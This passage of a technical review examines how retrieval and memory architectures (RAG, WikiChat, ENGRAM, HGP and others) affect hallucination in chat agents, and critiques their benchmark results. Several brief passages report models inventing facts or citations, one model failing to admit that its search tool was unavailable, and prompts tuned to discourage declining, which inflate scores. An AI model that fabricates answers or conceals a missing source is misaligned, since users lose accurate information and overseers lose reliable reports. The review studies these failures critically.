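| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

The best system reduced the share of false replies by 60 percentage points, a relative reduction of nearly 90%. When asked about Henry, BART-Large alone generated a reply that he was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. The overall reduction is far too large to be noise in a sample of 100 replies, but the difference between 7.9% and 9.6% could easily be noise. Engagement scores fell somewhat because some replies followed the retrieved text too closely.

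FiD-RAG gave more than twice as many false replies with 25 passages as with 5. Shuster and colleagues also noticed that RAG-Token hallucinated more than RAG-Sequence. RAG-Token applies the weighted sum at every word instead of to the whole reply, so one word can draw mainly on one passage and the next word on another, and a reply about Henry could name somebody else's club. This mixing can't be the full explanation, though, because FiD-RAG also combines all its passages while writing, and with five passages it had the lowest hallucination rate of all.

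Another of their measurements suggests that the search was the weak part. They scored the word overlap between each reply and the passage the human speaker had used, from 0 to 100. BART-Large scored 17.7 alone, 26.0 with RAG-Token retrieval, and 61.2 when the researchers gave it the right passage. Retrieval achieved about a fifth of the gain that came from supplying the right passage. A reply can score low on this measure and still be true if it uses a different passage.

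In 2022, Shuster and others at Meta released BlenderBot 3. Its largest version had 175 billion parameters, a search engine and a long-term memory. A language model decided whether to search, wrote the query, picked out the useful text and composed the reply. Lam and Semnani cite its published factual error rate of 2.1% and human rating of 4.45 out of 5. When they asked it who had won the men's singles at the 2023 Australian Open, it answered that Daniil Medvedev had beaten Novak Djokovic in straight sets, but Djokovic had won the title. It also recommended the film of Haruki Murakami's *After Dark* as one of its favourites, though Lam and Semnani note that *After Dark* is a book.

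The low error rate probably reflects easy test conversations. Lam and Semnani report that an early, smaller BlenderBot with no retrieval had an error rate of 5.1%, so the search engine could have lowered the rate by at most three percentage points on that test. They blame the usual method of the time, in which crowdworkers chatted about subjects they already knew. The model's training data covers such subjects well, and the conversations go out of date.

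Semnani, Yao, Zhang and Lam built WikiChat in 2023 to handle harder subjects. It uses seven prompts:

1. Write a search query from the conversation, with which the software searches Wikipedia.
2. Summarise each retrieved passage and discard what is irrelevant.
3. Separately, have the model answer from its parameters.
4. Split that answer into individual claims.
5. Search for evidence on each claim and drop those without support.
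6. Draft a reply from the surviving claims and the summaries.
7. Refine the draft.

If nothing survives, the draft stage produces an apology for not being sure. A reply takes 5 + n + c calls to the model, where n is the number of retrieved passages and c is the number of claims, so a reply with three passages and four claims takes 12 calls. A typical reply took 40 seconds with GPT-4. Lam and Semnani later trained a small LLaMA model to imitate the pipeline, and it produced a reply in about five seconds.

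For the evaluation, GPT-4 played the user in conversations on popular Wikipedia pages, rarely viewed ones, and ones edited heavily in 2023. Each system produced 600 turns. Crowdworkers checked the individual claims, and the table gives the percentage that were correct.

| System | Popular | Rarely viewed | Recent | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 94.9 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 66.1 |
| WikiChat with GPT-4 | 98.8 | 94.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 |
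| WikiChat with GPT-3.5 | 97.1 | 82.2 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| WikiChat with LLaMA | 95.2 | 87.1 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
| Atlas | 90.6 | 86.5 | 89.4 | 88.8 |

The store added four points on popular subjects and 51 on recent ones. A test that uses only familiar topics, as BlenderBot's apparently did, would have missed most of the benefit. Wikipedia seems to have been both the store and the reference for checking replies, so a reply that repeated a Wikipedia error would have counted as correct.

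Atlas, an earlier retrieval system, shows that an agent can score well on accuracy by saying very little. In a conversation about an actress, it said twice that she had a YouTube channel. Raters gave it 2.8 out of 5 for being informative, compared with 4.6 for WikiChat and 4.8 for GPT-4 alone.

WikiChat's checking step discarded from 20% of the model's own claims on popular subjects to 56% on recent ones. Still, 27% of the facts in its replies came from the model rather than the first search. Lam and Semnani conclude that the pipeline needs both sources, provided it checks the model's claims. How well the checking works depends on the model and the evidence. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), web search helped five Qwen3 models detect and correct false statements. The stronger models gained little, and weaker ones with search could still do worse than the best models without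 it.

### Web search and recent models

With web search, current models answer short factual questions almost perfectly. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) mention in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 with search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA, a standard set of such questions in which about 3% of the reference answers are wrong. They built a much harder test of 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the agent must cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge then finds the source, reads the full text and decides whether it supports the claim.

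The table gives the hallucination rate, averaged over the three turns, for the two models tested both with and without search. The first three rows count claims, while the programming row counts replies that contain an invented package, function or argument.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
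| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by under a third for GPT-5.2. The rate rose slightly in two cells, possibly by chance. The rates look high partly because a true claim counts as a hallucination if its citation does not support it, so they are not comparable with WikiChat's. In a check of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human readers on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

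Search eliminated most invented sources. On research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Even with search, the models often found the right paper but attributed details to it that it didn't contain, as GPT-5.2 did in 51.6% of claims. Fan and colleagues point out that neither model could open PDF files from the search results, and many papers exist mainly as PDFs. In those cases the answer was in the store, but the agent could read little more than the paper's bibliographic details.

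The conversations also got worse as they went on, except in programming, where the questions became narrower. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first turn reappeared later, much like the copied errors that Huang and colleagues found in real chats.

Fan and colleagues ran a separate test with short questions to see when models guess. The models tended to decline questions about artworks or papers that did not exist, but more often made up answers about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure subjects leave some trace in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile. This explanation fits the WikiChat results, in which nearly half of GPT-4's claims about subjects with rarely viewed Wikipedia pages were wrong. A store is most useful for these obscure subjects, as long as it covers them.

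Error rates in ordinary use are much lower. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of the claims from GPT-5's thinking version were incorrect, and 4.8% of its replies had at least one major error. For the older GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%. All the models could browse the web, so the comparison measures how much the models improved but not how much browsing helped.

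Newer models have improved further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released in September, made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations that users had flagged as wrong. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are hard, so the results don't show how often the models make errors in everyday use. OpenAI also gave the models tasks that needed a search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often they failed to admit this in their final message. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that training can reduce guessing when a store returns nothing, without any change to the store.

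### Van Gogh's life as a set of memories

A persona store must supply facts about a character and keep the agent in that character's voice. In *Cognitively-Inspired Episodic Memory Architectures for Accurate and Efficient Character AI*, Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola (2025) built a chatbot that speaks as Vincent van Gogh. They call its store episodic because every record is a dated event with a place and people. But in use it resembles the world-knowledge stores above, since its contents come from books and never change.

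The sources were a 976-page biography, cut into roughly 912 pieces, and 863 letters to and from the painter. A language model prompted as a screenwriter turned each piece into a scene with a first-person voiceover. Prompted as a biographer, the model then extracted the date, place, people and emotions, wrote one sentence of context, and rated the event's importance from 1 to 10. Software converted the places into map coordinates and the emotions into scores for pleasantness and intensity. This process produced 1,774 memories.

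Each memory has a short factual summary as well as the voiceover. The search compares the user's question with the summaries, because people ask about topics and dates and don't phrase questions like diary entries. The software then adds the full voiceovers of the three best matches to the prompt. A separate index holds the current conversation. If the user returns to an earlier subject, the software uses that exchange as a new query to fetch a related memory from the biography.

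All the slow work happens once, before anyone talks to the chatbot. Assembling a prompt took 0.52 seconds on average, not counting the time to write the reply. Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola estimate 15 to 30 seconds or more for systems that call a model several times per reply, but they did not time any such system.

They compared the chatbot with ordinary retrieval over the raw biography and letters. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to 33 questions, seeing each pair in both orders. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers, each system won 6 times, with 21 ties. The memory system won 15 to 8 with 10 ties when GPT-3.5 wrote them, and 15 to 6 with 12 ties when an older GPT-3 model did. A fair coin would give a split as uneven as 15 to 8 about one time in five, so the evidence for the claimed advantage with small models is only suggestive. The benefit of having a store at all is clearer, since the full system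 beat a version with only a fixed description of the character 23 to 4.

A second evaluation on 60 questions measured faithfulness, the proportion of claims in a reply that the retrieved text supports. The memory system scored 0.73 with GPT-4, compared with 0.58 for ordinary retrieval. The scores were 0.76 and 0.66 with GPT-3.5, and 0.36 and 0.19 with GPT-3.

A weakness of this measure is that a language model rewrote the text used as evidence. In one example, the source line describes Theo urging his brother to moderate his painting pace. In the finished memory, Van Gogh asks, "how can I deny the fervor that fuels my existence?" Nothing in the source line supports that. A reply that repeats it would count as faithful, although the model invented it in response to the screenwriter prompt. Manual review found 14 memories with dates outside Van Gogh's lifetime, under 1% of the total. But a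 wrong date within his 37 years would be harder to notice, and Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola acknowledge that a thorough check would need experts.

They also checked whether the chatbot lapsed into talking about Van Gogh in the third person. A pattern search for phrases such as "Van Gogh" followed by a verb found no lapses in about 200 test conversations. Ordinary retrieval had produced some in preliminary tests, though they don't report how many. They attribute the difference to the first-person records, which is plausible because models tend to continue in the style of the text they read. The search was not a formal measure of hallucination, and a reply can stay in the first person and still be false. Their closest test for invention was one question about a date on which nothing notable happened, and the chatbot said it had no specific memory of that day.

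### The Kent hybrid

Asaduzzaman, Giorgi and Masala (2025) took the psychology more literally in *Filtering hallucinations and omissions in Large Language Models through a cognitive architecture*, joining GPT-3.5 to ANNABELL, a network of over two million artificial neurons based on Baddeley's model of working memory. ANNABELL has a short-term store that attends to up to four words at a time, a long-term store of phrases, and a central executive that controls what moves between them. Another part records which sequences of internal actions led to valid answers, so the network can reuse them on similar questions.

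When the user types a message, the software finds the five most relevant stored sentences by matching words, giving more weight to rare words. ANNABELL uses these sentences to produce an answer. A controller then combines the message, the sentences and ANNABELL's answer into a prompt for GPT-3.5, which writes the final reply.

The persona was a fictional four-year-old, also called Annabell, with twenty people around her whose jobs, habits and tastes were recorded. Asaduzzaman and colleagues held four conversations in the role of a parent, and repeated them with GPT-3.5 alone and with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The hybrid's hallucination rate was 4.27%, compared with 38.12% for GPT-3.5 and about 42% for Gemini. Its omission rate was 6.22%, compared with 36.02% for GPT-3.5 and about 33% for Gemini. The paper reports the fall in hallucinations from 38.12% to 4.27% as a reduction of 33.85%, but this is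 a fall of 33.85 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 89%.

One of the stored facts is that Annabell's sister Susan does not like dolls. GPT-3.5 replied that Susan enjoyed playing with them, while the hybrid answered correctly but added that she "prefers other toys and activities", which no stored fact supports. Asaduzzaman and colleagues counted only statements inconsistent with the data and excluded harmless invention, so their rates leave out some faithfulness hallucinations. The models by themselves also sometimes dropped the role. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote that a virtual assistant has no friends. In a separate test of 18 items on counting and comparing small numbers, GPT-3.5 made 10 errors, Gemini made 3 and the hybrid made 1.

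The test favoured the hybrid, because the questions came from the dataset ANNABELL had already been trained and validated on. It is also unclear how much of that dataset the other two models could read. Asaduzzaman and colleagues write that its 4,176 tokens exceeded both context windows, but all of it should have fitted in the windows they list, which are 16,385 and one million tokens. They did not test GPT-3.5 with the five retrieved sentences but without ANNABELL, so ordinary retrieval may account for most of the improvement.

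## Separate episodic and semantic stores for past conversation

The Van Gogh chatbot's developers could fill its store before anyone talked to it. An agent that remembers its users has to build its store from what they say, and one message may contain both an event and a lasting fact. Clay and colleagues wanted agents to have episodic and semantic memory, which a developer can provide with two stores or with one that mixes the records. To test whether separation helps, a researcher has to keep the records the same and change only how the software searches them, but most published comparisons change other things as well.

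### How ENGRAM files a message

ENGRAM is a convenient system to examine because it has few parts. Daivik Patel and Shrenik Patel of Rutgers University released it in November 2025. As *ENGRAM* describes, it has an episodic store for events, a semantic store for facts and preferences, and a procedural store for instructions and methods. (Procedural memory is the psychologists' term for knowing how to do something, such as riding a bicycle.)

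When a message arrives, a language model acts as a router. It returns three bits, one per store, and a 1 means that the message belongs in that store. A message can go to more than one. For each store with a 1, another prompt has the model write a record, to which the software adds an embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text's meaning in dense retrieval:

- episodic record = (title, one-sentence summary, date, embedding)
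- semantic record = (fact, date, embedding)
- procedural record = (title, steps, date, embedding)

In an invented example, a message dated 3 June 2026 reads, "Priya started nursery yesterday. She's allergic to peanuts, so I packed rice cakes." The router would return (1, 1, 0). The episodic record might have the title "Priya starts nursery" and the summary "Priya started nursery and took rice cakes". Its date would be 2 June, because the model is prompted to work out when the event happened. The semantic record would be "Priya is allergic to peanuts".

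This step can lose information however many stores there are. With the semantic prompt, the model is told to extract one key fact per message, so if the user had also named Priya's teacher, the name would be stored only if the model included it in the episodic summary. The published prompts also supply each message without the turns before it. If a user answers "Yes, both of them", the model has nothing to show what "both" refers to.

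To answer a question, the software turns it into an embedding q and compares q with each record's embedding m by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|)

The numerator multiplies the numbers in the same position in the two lists and adds the results, and the denominator adjusts for the size of the numbers. Identical lists have a similarity of 1. For example, if each list has only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

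The software searches each store s separately and merges the results:

R_s(q) = the k records in store s with the highest similarity to q

R(q) = Truncate₂₅(Dedup(R_episodic(q) ∪ R_semantic(q) ∪ R_procedural(q)))

Dedup removes duplicates and Truncate₂₅ cuts the list to 25 records. For LoCoMo's two-person conversations, the software stores each speaker's memories separately so the model does not attribute one person's words to the other. It then writes each record into the prompt as a date followed by text.

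Those lines do not include the record's type, so the model that writes the reply can tell an event from a fact only by the wording. Separating the stores can therefore affect the reply only through extraction and search.

To write its records, ENGRAM needs one call to the router and up to three calls for extraction per message, so a conversation of 600 turns takes between 600 and 2,400 calls. ENGRAM took a median of 1.5 seconds to answer a LoCoMo question, compared with 9.9 seconds for a full-context agent, but the 1.5 seconds exclude the time spent writing the records beforehand.

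### How a shared ranking can hide a fact

The main argument for separate stores is that mixed records interfere with each other during search. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian et al., 2026) describes a coding assistant whose user once wrote "always target Java 11". Months later, a week of wordy records of the assistant's work dominates the search results, and the preference no longer appears, even though it is still stored.

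The same thing could happen to Priya's allergy. Suppose the user asks, "What could I bake for the party at Priya's nursery?" and the prompt has room for four records. The similarity scores below are invented.

| Record | Store | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The user baked peanut cookies for a neighbour's party | Episodic | 0.71 |
| The user took a cake to the nursery open day | Episodic | 0.66 |
| The user bought a cake tin | Episodic | 0.61 |
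| Priya started nursery and took rice cakes | Episodic | 0.58 |
| Priya is allergic to peanuts | Semantic | 0.49 |
| The user's oven runs hot | Semantic | 0.44 |

A single ranking returns the four events, so the model reads about the successful peanut cookies but not the allergy, and may well suggest peanut cookies. If the software instead takes the best two records from each store, the retrieved records include the allergy.

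But if each store returns up to four records and the software keeps the four with the highest similarity, the result is the same four events as before. This holds in general, because any record among the 25 best overall is also among the 25 best in its own store. Separate searches keep a fact from being crowded out only if the final list reserves places for each store, or if each store returns fewer records than the final list can hold.

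It is unclear whether ENGRAM meets this condition. In its published walkthrough, it retrieves 25 records from each store by default, and the final list also has 25. The paper does not specify how the merged list is ordered before the software cuts it. If the list is ordered by similarity, the three searches return what a single search would have returned. If the episodic records come first, they can fill the whole list. Alternating between the stores would keep facts in the list, but the formulas do not include this step.

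Interference should also be milder in ordinary chat than in the example from Jayaram and colleagues. A coding assistant may produce thousands of log entries for each stated preference, while one chat message adds at most one record to each of ENGRAM's stores.

### ENGRAM against the full conversation

On the usual 1,540 LoCoMo questions, ENGRAM answered 77.55% correctly and a full-context agent answered 72.60%. Both used GPT-4o-mini, which also judged the answers. ENGRAM's prompts contained about 900 tokens of records, while the full conversations average about 16,000 tokens.

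The judge may have scored ENGRAM too generously. ENGRAM had the highest score of the six memory systems compared but the lowest word overlap with the reference answers, at 21 out of 100, against 43 for Mem0 and 44 for MemOS. The paper attributes the low overlap to longer replies. That may be right, but the penfieldlabs audit found that LoCoMo's judge often accepted vague answers on the right topic, and a long reply is more likely to touch on the topic.

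ENGRAM's lead over full context was larger on LongMemEval-S, where it scored 71.40% to full context's 56.20% while using about 1% of the text. The last column of the table gives the percentages as numbers of questions.

| Type of question | Full context | ENGRAM | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several sessions | 39.10% | 60.15% | +28 of 133 |
| Time | 37.59% | 55.64% | +24 of 133 |
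| User's preferences | 23.33% | 93.33% | +21 of 30 |
| What the user said | 82.86% | 97.14% | +10 of 70 |
| What the assistant said | 92.86% | 87.50% | −3 of 56 |
| Updated facts | 79.49% | 74.36% | −4 of 78 |
| All | 56.20% | 71.40% | +76 of 500 |

The two losses total seven questions and could be due to chance, though both have a plausible cause. An assistant's message is often a long list or recipe, and ENGRAM reduces it to a sentence or two, except where the procedural store keeps the steps. When a fact changes, ENGRAM keeps both the old and new records and relies on a prompt instruction to prefer the most recent, which doesn't help if the search returns only the old one.

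The gains are substantial, but they come from comparing a short selection of text with about 100,000 tokens that GPT-4o-mini used badly, which makes them evidence for selecting text. The LongMemEval test did not include a single-store version of ENGRAM, so it doesn't show whether separating the selected records by type helps.

The scores also don't show how often ENGRAM makes things up. The Patels excluded LoCoMo's adversarial questions, which test fabrication most directly. LongMemEval has 30 unanswerable questions, but the published results combine them with other question types.

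Some features of the design could encourage guessing. The search returns the best 25 matches even if all of them are poor, so the model rarely gets an empty result as a sign that there is nothing to find. Reserving places for each store would make this worse, since a store with nothing relevant would still contribute its closest records. The prompt instructs the model to base its answer solely on the memories and to give specific dates, but doesn't instruct it to decline if the answer is missing.

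### The store that did worse than its parts

The case for separate stores rests mostly on another of the Patels' experiments. They tested ENGRAM on LoCoMo with only one of its stores at a time, and then with what the paper describes as a single undifferentiated store. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Version | One fact | Several facts | Dates and order | Open-domain | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
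| All three stores | 79.90 | 79.79 | 70.79 | 72.92 | 77.55 |
| Episodic only | 72.06 | 61.70 | 67.60 | 45.83 | 66.60 |
| Semantic only | 65.40 | 58.87 | 59.81 | 41.67 | 61.56 |
| Procedural only | 65.28 | 53.19 | 32.09 | 47.92 | 55.06 |
| One undivided store | 52.44 | 46.10 | 35.51 | 33.33 | 46.56 |

(In the last row, the four category scores are in the only order that fits both the number of questions of each type and the reported total. The total for the episodic-only version should probably be 67.60, which is what its category scores work out to.)

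The undivided store scored 31 points below the full system, and *ENGRAM* takes this as confirmation that separation is a key factor. But the undivided store also scored 20 points below the episodic store alone, which is strange if it held the same records as the three separate stores, because it would then contain everything in the episodic store. Crowding could explain some of the drop, since one message can produce three similar records, which would take up places that other messages need. But the full system also has to fit the records from all three stores into 25 places, and it scored 77.55%.

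Another result in the same paper makes crowding even less likely to be the main cause. A plain retrieval agent given two 128-token pieces of raw conversation answered 60.03% of the questions correctly, so an undivided store can do much better than 46.56% with very little text.

A simpler explanation is that the records changed along with the store. The paper states that this version "removes typed routing" and collapses "all utterances" into one store. In the full system, the router selects the extraction prompt for each message. Without a router, the software must have used one prompt for everything or stored the messages as they were. The paper doesn't specify which, or whether this version kept the dates or the division between speakers. If the messages were stored unprocessed, the software would not have converted "yesterday" to a calendar date, and it might not have attached a name to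 first-person sentences.

The scores on questions about dates offer a clue. The undivided store got 35.51% of these questions right, close to the 32.09% of the procedural-only version, whose extraction prompt has no instructions about time. The clue is weak because the semantic-only version scored 59.81% even though its prompt has no such instructions either.

The 31 points therefore measure the combined effect of separation and whatever else changed. The comparison with the episodic store alone is easier to interpret. Adding the other two stores raised the score by about ten points, with the biggest gains on open-domain questions and on those that combine several facts. This shows that writing several kinds of record about the same conversation helps, though the same records might have helped just as much in one store. A second record gives the search another chance to match the question,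 and it may preserve a detail that the first left out.

The results also suggest that the types don't divide the content very cleanly. LoCoMo's questions are about people's lives, not about how to do things, but the procedural store alone was enough to answer 65.28% of the single-fact questions. Either the router marks many ordinary messages as procedural, or the Patels sent every message to that store for this test. The episodic-only and semantic-only scores add up to 128%, so both versions must have answered at least 28% of the same questions correctly, apparently because much of the same information was in both stores.

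A better experiment would write one set of records, label each with its type, and search the set in two ways. One search would rank all the records together, and the other would retrieve a fixed number of each type. Both would give the model the same total number of records.

### HGP's comparison of typed and unified search

Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *HGP*, came closer to this experiment. Their system is meant for personal devices, where calling a large model for every message would be slow. A small classifier does most of the routing and takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a language model. If the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, a language model chooses the type, and the classifier later trains on that choice. The threshold falls with each iteration t:

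threshold = max(0.5, 0.9 × e^(−0.05t))

It starts at 0.9, drops to about 0.70 at the fifth iteration, and reaches its floor of 0.5 at the twelfth. In a test, this cut calls to the language model from 2,400 to 807. The classifier's micro-F1 score was 0.91. If each piece of text has a single correct type, this score equals accuracy, so about one piece in eleven went to the wrong store.

HGP gives each type of memory its own structure. It stores events in a graph that links each one to the people and places involved and to earlier or later events. It stores facts about the user as triples, such as (user, allergy, ibuprofen). Procedures are trees of conditions and actions, for example a rule to check for bleeding risk before combining certain painkillers with aspirin.

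Zhou and colleagues tested these features on PAL-Set, a dataset of user logs and conversations. In one task, the agent chooses among several proposed solutions and is scored on how well its choice fits the user's needs. In the other, it writes a solution, which an LLM judge rates from 1 to 10.

| Memory | Selection score | Written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 20.34 | 7.31 |
| Whole log in the prompt | 25.00 | 7.32 |
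| One store for all types | 25.15 | 7.18 |
| Separate types, no graphs | 33.66 | 7.29 |
| Full HGP | 35.58 | 7.46 |
| HGP without episodic memory | 28.83 | 7.09 |
| HGP without semantic memory | 25.71 | 7.23 |
| HGP without procedural memory | 33.10 | 7.31 |

Separating the types raised the selection score by 8.5 points, and adding the graphs raised it by another 1.9. This pattern fits the interference argument well. With everything in one store, the agent scored 25.15, about as low as the 25.71 the full system scored without semantic memory. One would expect this if events had pushed the facts about the user out of the retrieval results.

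The number of records retrieved could also explain the gain. On PAL-Set, the search returned three records (k = 3), but the paper does not specify whether this means three in total or three from each store. If it was three in total, the typed version did better with the same amount of text, which would be strong evidence for interference in a very small prompt. If it was three from each store, the typed version may have had up to nine records against three, and the extra text could have produced the gain.

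For written solutions, the choice of memory made little difference. All scores fell between 7.09 and 7.46, and the agent with separate memory types scored slightly lower than the one with no history. Zhou and colleagues don't report error ranges for either task. On LoCoMo, HGP answered 65.08% of the questions correctly, compared with 59.35% for retrieval over single turns, but they did not test a version with one store on LoCoMo. They also left out the adversarial questions, saying these lack reference answers.

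HGP has a fourth component, a working memory that tracks unfinished tasks. Zhou and colleagues could not evaluate it numerically because neither dataset labels such tasks. Their evidence is one constructed case in which a user with gastritis asks for dinner suggestions. HGP first points out that the user has not yet taken the medicine due before the meal, while an agent with Mem0 suggests suitable food without the reminder.

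### Retrieving more instead

Interference occurs only when there are too few places. In the nursery example, a fifth place would have made room for the allergy even with a single store.

Abtahi, Rahnema and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Memanto* that this works at a larger scale. Their system, from the company Moorcheh AI, labels each record with one of 13 types, including commitment, goal and error. They justify the types partly by citing ENGRAM's ablation. They also asked Anthropic's Claude about the limits of its own memory, and one problem in its answer was that episodic, semantic and procedural memory ended up in a single store. Claude's answer is weak evidence, because a model's description of its own memory doesn't measure anything about search.

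Their experiments varied the search settings, the prompts and the language model, but never removed the types. The largest gain came from retrieving more. The system answered 56.6% of the LongMemEval-S questions correctly with at most 10 records, and 77.0% with up to 40 and a slightly looser similarity threshold. Later, raising the limit to 100 and loosening the threshold again added 5.8 points. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4 to Gemini 3 brought the final score to 89.8%.

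All of these results came from a single search per question. On questions about the user's preferences, where typed facts might help most, the final system scored 93.3%, the same as ENGRAM. An agent can therefore do well on these questions without a separate search for each type, although the comparison isn't a fair test of typing because Gemini 3 is far stronger than GPT-4o-mini.

ENGRAM's own results show the same pattern, but less strongly. Its LoCoMo score was 75.65% with 20 records, 77.55% with 25 and 80.43% with 60. The longest list used 4.6 times as much text as the list of 25.

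These gains are in accuracy, and more text may still lead to more false statements, as it did in Shuster and colleagues' 2021 experiments. Current models handle irrelevant text much better, but Abtahi and colleagues did not count fabricated answers. They also used prompts designed partly to stop the model from declining ambiguous questions. Such prompts can raise the score on a set where 94% of the questions have answers, while making the agent more likely to invent an answer when there is none.

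Separate search therefore looks most useful when the prompt has to stay very short, as on a phone, or when one kind of record far outnumbers another. In a typical chat with a current model, retrieving 60 or 100 records from one store may work as well.

### Are the types more than tags?

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 435 works, raises a more basic objection. It compares current agents with Soar and ACT-R, two hand-built computer models of human thought that predate language models. Those programs represented facts and procedures as different kinds of object, and their architecture kept the two apart. In an agent built on a language model, facts, events and procedures are often all pieces of text in the same database, distinguished only by a tag, so nothing in the architecture stops a procedural lesson from overwriting a fact.

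Tagging each record by type is enough for search, because software that ranks only the records tagged "semantic" gets the same results as software with a separate semantic database. HGP's results support this, since keeping the types apart accounted for most of its gain on the selection task, and giving them different structures added little. The interference argument and the objection can therefore both be right.

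The objection matters more for what happens to a record after the agent has stored it. Jayaram and colleagues point out that facts change and need updating, while the record of an event should stay as it was. An event can be summarized as long as the original still exists, but a fact has to remain exact. A tag lets a system treat the two types differently, but developers still have to write the code that does so. In ENGRAM, the type determines the extraction prompt and the store to search, but the system has no separate rules for updating facts, so if Priya outgrows her allergy, the old record stays in the semantic store.

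Tags can also be wrong, and HGP's classifier appears to misfile about 9% of records. HGP may still find a misfiled record because it searches every store for each question, but a preference filed as an event would be missing from the user's profile. An agent that searched only the store it selected as relevant would miss the record.

Systems also differ in what they call episodic memory. In another survey, *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) favour keeping the memory types apart and blame many failures on systems that collapse them into one vector store or summary. They also warn against taking the psychology too literally. An agent retrieves an engineered record from its episodic store. In ENGRAM, that record is a third-person summary written by a language model, while Wang and colleagues store the user's original turn. Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola used "episodic" for scenes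 that a model adapted from a biography. Because the records differ, a test of episodic memory in one of these systems is weak evidence about the others.

Han and colleagues' warning about semantic memory concerns errors more directly. They note that turning an observation into a general fact may erase its source, any doubt about it, and any conflicting version. Suppose the user had written, "We think Priya might be allergic to peanuts. The test is on Friday." ENGRAM's semantic prompt requires exact names and numbers but has no instruction to preserve uncertainty, so the stored fact could easily be "Priya is allergic to peanuts".

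HGP's extraction prompt has the model rate its confidence in each fact. "I like basketball" rates at least 0.9 as evidence that the user likes the sport, while "I went to play basketball yesterday" rates between 0.5 and 0.69, since it may have been a single occasion. The prompt discourages facts rated below 0.5. For facts rated higher, Zhou and colleagues do not describe passing the rating to the model that writes the reply, so that model may treat a guess and a plain statement as equally certain.

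## Turning episodes into lasting facts

Consolidation distils several episodes into a more general record. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* gives the example of a user who corrects the format of a date on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. An agent could keep three records of these corrections, or store the single fact that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY.

A designer has to decide what triggers consolidation, which text the model reads, what it writes, and whether the software keeps the original conversation. The last decision matters most for hallucination, because an agent can correct a bad summary only if it still has the conversation.

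### The theory of two learning systems

The usual justification for consolidation comes from McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. They proposed that the hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, while the neocortex changes only a little each time the brain reactivates that experience, for example during sleep. Over many reactivations, the neocortex retains what the reactivations have in common. In their example, someone watches Neil Armstrong step onto the moon during a grandfather's 70th birthday party. If the person later recalls the landing in many other settings, Armstrong's words remain and the party fades. The slow pace serves a purpose, since in computer models, learning new material gradually and mixing it with older material let a network find general patterns without a new item disrupting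 them.

Agents copy the two stores but not the slow learning. A language model writes the general record in a single call, sometimes from a handful of messages, whereas consolidation in people can take 15 years or more. Han and colleagues warn that compression and deletion in an agent are policy choices, not counterparts of what the brain does in sleep. The biology has also become more complicated since 1995. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* cites work in which people learned regularities within minutes, possibly using the hippocampus. The theory is a reasonable argument for keeping exact records alongside general ones, but it doesn't specify how many repetitions an agent should wait for before writing a general record.

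### When to consolidate

Many memory products call a language model after every message or exchange. Mem0, for example, has the model extract facts and then add, update or delete records. Other systems run on a fixed schedule. Milosevic's agent, for instance, rewrote its profile every ten messages.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LYCHEEMEMORY V2*, wait for a change of topic. Their software compares the embedding of each new exchange with the average of the current segment and with the exchange just before it:

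surprise = 1 − max(similarity to the segment's average, similarity to the previous exchange)

If the two similarities are 0.35 and 0.50, the surprise is 0.50. The surprise stays low when a conversation drifts gradually, because each exchange resembles the last. The software combines the surprise with measures of the segment's coherence and length, and closes the segment when the total passes a threshold. A language model reads the segment and writes its records only after the segment closes.

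Li and colleagues compared three triggers on LoCoMo with GPT-4.1-mini. The last column gives the number of tokens the model read and wrote to build the memory of one conversation.

| Trigger | Correct answers | Construction tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every exchange | 81.88% | 849,900 |
| Fixed windows | 82.40% | 174,700 |
| Change of topic | 89.22% | 204,100 |

Handling several exchanges at once used about 80% fewer tokens without reducing accuracy. Dividing the conversation at changes of topic then raised accuracy by almost seven points. The gain was larger on questions about dates, where accuracy was 86.60%, compared with 75.70% for fixed windows, perhaps because a fixed window can separate "the day after" from the event it refers to.

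### RecMem step by step

A change of topic shows that a stretch of talk has ended, but the talk may not be worth summarising. In *RecMem*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2026) use repetition to decide whether it is. Their system stores every exchange with little computation and calls a language model only when a subject keeps coming back. For casual conversation, they recommend a similarity threshold of 0.7 and a count of 5.

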